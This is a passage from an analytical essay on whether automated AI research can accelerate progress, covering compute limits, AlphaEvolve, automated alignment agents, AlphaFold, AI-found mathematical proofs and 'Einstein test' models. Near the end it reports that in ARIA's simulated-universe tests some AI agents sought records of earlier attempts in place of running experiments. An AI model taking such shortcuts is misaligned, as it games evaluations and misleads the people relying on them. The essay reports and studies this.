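Forethought also cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical one. AI systems may already have useful judgement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports a test by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models.

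If one experiment in 100 now finds an improvement, even perfect judgement would reduce the number of experiments by at most a factor of 100, because somebody still has to run the good one. This suggests a high but finite ceiling. Forethought's best guess is similar, an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. It says the difference within this range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold is too high, since the table already shows a threefold difference when labour has grown 1,000-fold.

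### Better algorithms and smaller experiments

Another objection is that effective compute wouldn't stay fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, and twice as many AI researchers. Both K and L double, so Y doubles whatever the elasticity. A laboratory could then ease its shortage of compute with ideas for better algorithms.

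A sceptic can reply with Whitfill and Wu's count of full-size experiments. If laboratories use better algorithms to train a more capable model with the same compute, a full-size test takes as much compute as before, so they can't run more of them. The objection therefore holds only if small experiments are informative. If results from runs a thousandth of full size carried over reliably to full-size runs, a laboratory could run a thousand small tests with the compute of one full-size test.

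Forethought points out that the number of full-size training runs the world's chips can support has been shrinking. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold, so at those rates the number falls by roughly a fifth to a third each year. If algorithmic progress required such runs, it should have slowed, but Forethought sees no sign that it did.

This reply is weaker if most of the measured progress came from two scale-dependent changes, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, rather than from a steady supply of new algorithms. Rising compute could then have kept the measured rate high even while researchers found fewer new ideas.

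Eight GPUs were enough to show that the transformer worked, whereas a test on the smallest GPT-3 model made few-shot learning look harmful. Small experiments are probably good enough to test many routine improvements, but they can miss abilities that appear only in large models, and those abilities have been some of the most important discoveries in machine learning.

### A theory that replaces experiments

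A good theory could make many experiments unnecessary. If Hoffmann and his colleagues had been able to calculate the best balance between a network's size and the amount of its training text, they could have checked the answer with a few runs instead of training more than 400 models. The premise that progress needs experiments reflects the present state of theory, and an AI system that produced such theories would weaken it.

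So far, theories of neural networks have mostly come after the measurements they explain, as with the scaling laws, and researchers also need experiments to choose between rival theories. A theory would save the most compute if it predicted what happens in models larger than anyone has built, but nobody would know whether to trust the prediction without a large training run.

Forethought mentions an extreme case in which a huge number of automated researchers work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so that labour fully replaces experimental compute. The ceiling therefore can't be absolute in principle. But these researchers would themselves run on chips, and reasoning through every multiplication would take far more compute than running the network.

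### The AI researcher as an instrument

AI researchers run on chips, so labour and tools are less distinct than the production function suggests. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models a laboratory that buys its AI labour as compute. AI systems have to become able to do a larger share of research tasks and also do more work per chip. If they only learn to do more tasks, the laboratory has to divide the same chips among more tasks.

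Tadepalli tried 200,000 combinations of plausible values, and progress accelerated without more chips or people in 49 per cent of them. The 49 per cent isn't a probability, because the values come from noisy data on past progress. In 80 per cent of the combinations, work per chip was a tighter limit than the range of tasks. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, and including it would probably make acceleration less common.

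An AI that does research can also be seen as a new instrument. It is software that extends what people can measure, make and compute, as a telescope extends what they can see. On this reading, its arrival is a tool-driven revolution, whatever it goes on to discover. The timing rule supports this reading, because I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, about sixty years before there were systems that could do much of the work.

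But this reading can make the label "tool-driven" too broad. Suppose an AI system studied results that everyone already had and produced a theory of neural networks as important as Lavoisier's theory of burning. If we called that discovery tool-driven, we would be saying who made it, but not whether it depended on new evidence or a new explanation of old evidence. Krauss's finding that every major discovery used a sophisticated method has the same weakness.

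An AI researcher also differs from earlier instruments because it might both find something new, as Herschel's telescope did, and work out what it is, as Lexell did. It therefore makes sense to classify the arrival of AI researchers separately from their discoveries. Judged by its timing, the arrival is tool-driven. A discovery would still be idea-driven under Dyson's definition if it explained old facts in a new way.

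If AI researchers count as tools, it becomes trivially true that tools limit automated research. What remains open is whether a laboratory is shorter of chips for running AI researchers or of chips for running experiments. Suppose all its researchers are AI systems, labour and experiments have equal weight, and it starts by dividing its chips equally. If each chip that runs AI researchers then does q times as much work, the production function implies that the best division is

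chips for researchers ÷ chips for experiments = q^(elasticity − 1)

When q is 100, the ratio falls to a tenth if the elasticity is 0.5, because the laboratory soon has all the labour it can use. If the elasticity is 2, the ratio rises to 100.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. We would expect that share to rise if AI labour were a good substitute for experiments. It would also rise while AI systems took over work that people used to do, because human labour was never counted as compute.

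## What AI research systems have discovered so far

AI systems have produced many results, which we can classify separately from the systems themselves. Some are improved tools, such as a program that does the same job faster. Others refine a known method, whereas a new concept, such as Lavoisier's account of burning, changes what people think the problem is. To classify a result, we need to know what people gave the system, what it searched through and who judged the outcome.

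### Programs that a computer can score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves computer programs by imitating natural selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model alters some of the best programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the new versions. The user also supplies a description of the problem and a first program, which can be naive.

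Its best-known result concerns the multiplication of two 4 × 4 tables of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 tables with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice handles 4 × 4 tables with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 for complex numbers. The saving grows with size, because a large table is a 4 × 4 table of smaller ones:

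multiplications for an n × n table = n^2.793 with AlphaEvolve's method, n^2.807 with Strassen's

For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, that is 12 per cent fewer multiplications. A program may not run any faster, because the method also requires many additions. A follow-up, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026), gives a version with 204 other operations that also works for ordinary numbers, but reports no measured gain in speed. AlphaEvolve therefore refined Strassen's method without changing the question he was asking.

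DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems and reported that it matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, and AlphaEvolve raised the known number from 592 to 593. DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve made one operation in the training of Gemini, its language model, 23 per cent faster. This cut total training time by 1 per cent, so the operation must have taken up only about 5 per cent of it. Faster algorithms like this one are improved tools, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) says the company has deployed such algorithms across its infrastructure.

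People did much of the work of turning each problem into one a computer could score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The search itself is easier to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

Anthropic gives each new Claude model a similar but narrower task, which is to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while passing fixed checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These are the company's own figures, and they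 depend on how slow the starting code was, so they don't imply that Anthropic could train its large models 52 times as fast.

The companies' figures from September 2026 are broader and harder to interpret. Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, but its own models made the ratings. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both claims are self-reported and describe how much work the systems do rather than what they have discovered.

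### A learned rule for learning

In reinforcement learning, researchers normally write the rule that determines what a program predicts and how it changes after each reward. Most rules make the program predict its total future reward. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., 2025) describes how researchers searched for a rule instead of writing one. Their game-playing agents made extra predictions that nobody had assigned a meaning. A second network, which served as the rule, used what happened in the games to set targets for the agents' choices and predictions. The researchers adjusted this network so that the agents it trained would earn more reward.

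They tested the resulting rule on 57 Atari games with a standard score:

(agent's points − points from random play) ÷ (human's points − points from random play)

A score of 1 matches a human player. Averaged over the middle half of the results, the learned rule scored 13.86, higher than any human-designed rule. It also did well on three sets of games not used in the search, and a rule learned from more varied games did even better.

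This rule is the best candidate for a new concept within machine learning. Oh and colleagues examined its extra predictions and found that some anticipated large rewards and others anticipated how undecided the agent would be. The researchers had not told the system to predict either. But the rule is a network full of numbers, and people can run it without knowing why it works, as Priestley ran the nitric oxide test. To count as a new concept, the rule would have to give researchers a principle they could state and apply to other problems.

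### Agents that run their own experiments

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents more freedom. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train ten faults out of small language models. One fault was sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, starting from a survey of the literature that other agents had written. For each attempt, an agent described its method in a short paper before seeing any results, then trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program calculated a score for each benchmark:

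share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

It combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a method that made no progress on even one benchmark scored zero overall.

The top-ranked methods also reduced all ten faults on benchmarks that the agents had never seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and they did so on all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas. This comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of 2 points, the luckiest would look about 5 points better than it was. The results on unseen benchmarks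 are therefore stronger evidence than the win over people. Anthropic, whose model did the research, was involved in the study.

Most of the methods were refinements. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already in the literature. Chen and colleagues then ran two agents that could use a method only if another model judged it novel enough. These agents found more unusual methods, but the methods weren't reliably better. For power-seeking, the winning method's novelty score rose from 42 to 66, compared with 41 for the human ideas, and the trained model behaved much better in long test conversations. For sycophancy, the more novel method did worse in such conversations.

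A result from an AI research system may not hold outside the original test, as an earlier Anthropic project shows. The project's agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic reports that they closed 97 per cent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision, compared with 23 per cent for two people who worked for about a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

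Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without a benchmark. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that new data differ from the old. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and GPUs. The original authors graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

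The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they tested them on small datasets, some invented for the purpose, and abandoned the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections the authors later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

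Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of compute doesn't explain the failure. The agents lacked the judgement that would let a laboratory make better use of scarce experiments. The evidence covers only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them. But the same faults appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. They plan to test newer models.

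### AlphaFold in the laboratory

AlphaFold has had a larger effect on science than any of these systems. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 protein structures that people had measured, and in 2020 the organisers of a blind contest compared its predictions with structures that were not yet public. DeepMind and its partners have since released more than 200 million predicted structures. People supplied the question and the standard of success, so AlphaFold is best seen as an instrument.

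AlphaFold can help recover the phases missing from X-ray pictures, which Watson and Crick had to do without. Crystallographers can estimate the phases from a roughly correct structure, such as one AlphaFold predicts. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues tested this in 2023, using X-ray data for 215 recently published structures. In 87 per cent of cases, their automatic procedure produced a model that closely matched at least half of the published structure.

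In a second study, Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions directly with maps from X-ray experiments. Many matched remarkably well, but some that AlphaFold rated as very reliable had parts in the wrong position. Terwilliger's team recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies research policy, found in 2025 that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. The most productive laboratories may have adopted it first, which would exaggerate the effect. These studies give no sign that AlphaFold has made laboratory measurements obsolete, and it seems to help people make more of them.

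### Mathematics and the problem of checking

In mathematics, people can establish whether an AI system's proposal is true even if nobody expected it, but this takes care. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model had only found solutions already in the literature. Four months later, OpenAI entered First Proof, a challenge with ten research-level problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert reviewers.

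A result from May 2026 is much stronger. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a 3 × 3 grid have 12 such pairs. He conjectured that for large n the number grows only slightly faster than n, so that for any fixed ε above zero it eventually stays below

n^(1 + ε)

An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this, which means that for some fixed ε there are arrangements with more pairs than that, however large n becomes. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof*, nine mathematicians received the counterexample, and Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of Erdős's problems and had exposed the earlier mistake, was an author on a paper that verified it.

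OpenAI's later *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports progress on ten more open problems. The company said that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even a complete Lean proof establishes only that the formal statement is true. Mathematicians still have to confirm that this statement is the theorem they care about, that nobody had proved it before and that it matters. Checking all 722 manuscripts will take a long time, so their number is not yet a good guide to how many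 important discoveries they contain.

Expert supervision can also make refinements much faster. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in particle theory and finishing the paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. The paper took more than 110 drafts. According to a June 2026 article that Willison (2026) quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao expects such collaborations to become common, with people doing the creative parts and AI doing most of the technical work.

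### Whether a fixed score allows only normal science

| System | What it searched | What judged the result | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs | The user's scoring program | Improved tools and refinements |
| Learned reinforcement-learning rule | Ways to update a network | Rewards in games | A refinement, perhaps with a new concept inside |
| Claude on training code | Faster versions of a program | Speed, after fixed checks | Improved tool |
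| Automated alignment researchers | Training methods and data | Benchmarks, some hidden | Refinements |
| Agents given unpublished questions | Hypotheses and experiments | The original authors | Minor findings |
| AlphaFold | Shapes of proteins | Measured structures | Improved tool |
| OpenAI's mathematics models | Proofs and counterexamples | Mathematicians or proof-checking software | New theorems, including at least one surprise |

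Most of these systems worked towards a standard people had set in advance. Some critics conclude that such systems can only do what Kuhn called normal science. Wolf, in *The Einstein AI model*, doubts that AI will compress a century of discoveries into a few years, because training and tests reward good answers to known questions, while great scientists ask questions nobody had thought of. Kuhn's account strengthens this argument, because if a revolution changes what counts as a good solution, a search that keeps only solutions that score well under the old standard will discard the first steps towards a new one.

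Copernicus's system did not predict the positions of the planets much better than Ptolemy's, so a contest scored on accuracy would have given little reason to prefer it. Kepler's ellipses would have won easily. A new concept can therefore gain little on a fixed score until it is well developed. The result also depends on what the score measures. A score that included the weight of burnt metals would have favoured oxygen over phlogiston, even if chemists who believed in phlogiston had designed it.

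In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warn that scientists may come to prefer questions that suit AI tools and then mistake those questions for the whole range of possible ones. Scientists might also think they understand a subject because they have a tool that predicts it. Messeri and Crockett draw on research about how people think and how groups share knowledge, but they do not measure how often these mistakes occur.

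In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI research covered a 4.6 per cent narrower range of topics. The narrowing is modest, and AI may not have caused all of it, since scientists use AI most where data are already plentiful. Most of the papers also involve people using AI as a tool, so they can't show what autonomous systems would choose to study.

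The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is the best evidence against the strong version of the argument. The standard of proof was fixed, but the result contradicted Erdős's expectation, and OpenAI says it has already led to further work. In Dyson's terms, the model found a new thing that has to be explained. It did not change what mathematicians count as a proof or a good problem, so it wasn't a revolution in Kuhn's sense. Still, work judged by a fixed standard can produce surprising results, and later researchers can build new concepts on them.

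Without a fixed score, results are harder to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when research is hard to judge, both people and AI reviewers can miss the same errors and become confident in a false result. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (November 2026), a theoretical paper, considers statements that a model's training data make plausible but don't settle. It derives a limit on how many true ones the model can produce for each false one. If this is right, a system that goes beyond what people know will produce errors along with its discoveries, and someone will need a way to tell them apart. The proof relies on a simplified picture of what a model can say, so it doesn't give the ratio for any real system.

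### Models that know nothing after a certain date

We could test for new concepts more directly by training a model only on texts from before a discovery and checking whether it gets there. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose this for breakthroughs such as relativity. The test bears on an old disagreement. If discovery consists of finding the shortest description of the data, a capable enough model should succeed. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that some discoveries instead change which explanations are possible. In 1900 Max Planck assumed that energy is exchanged in amounts of

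E = hν

where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. Nothing in classical mechanics suggested such an assumption.

The researcher Michael Hla has tried a small version of the test. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* reports that he trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He then gave it the results of experiments from the period. According to Mentat, the model once concluded that light must consist of separate parts, but it also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers.

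Neither the model's failures nor its occasional signs of success are strong evidence. It may have failed simply because it was too weak. If it read its text once, its training took about one seven-hundredth of the compute used for GPT-3. The successes are weak evidence because Hla knew which experiments would turn out to matter. Physicists in 1900 had to pick these out from many other puzzles, and that was part of the discovery.

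A larger model would help, but the supply of old text is limited. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on texts written before 1931. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that asking a modern model to write as if it were in the past did not produce convincing historical writing, and that only training from scratch on old text guarantees that no later ideas get in. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, restate famous discoveries as puzzles without the usual terms, but a modern model may still recognise the solution.

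A model's knowledge is also hard to cut off at an exact date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several historical models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Events became gradually harder for the models to predict, from shortly before their cutoffs to shortly after. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) found the same gradual change in a model of classical Chinese. It explains that people often write about events years later, so a collection that ends in 1840 contains little about the 1830s. A physics model with a 1905 cutoff could therefore have learned least about the most recent experiments, which it would need most.

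Invented worlds avoid these problems, because no book contains their laws. The British research agency ARIA tests AI agents on simulated universes with hidden rules (*Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes*, 2026). ARIA reports that in early runs some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, so the designers have to block such shortcuts. In another test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to reason about unfamiliar physics. The models passed 6 of 15 trials in a world where force produces speed instead of acceleration, 6 of 15 in a world with Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in a world with several invented laws, even though the judges applied fewer criteria in that last world.
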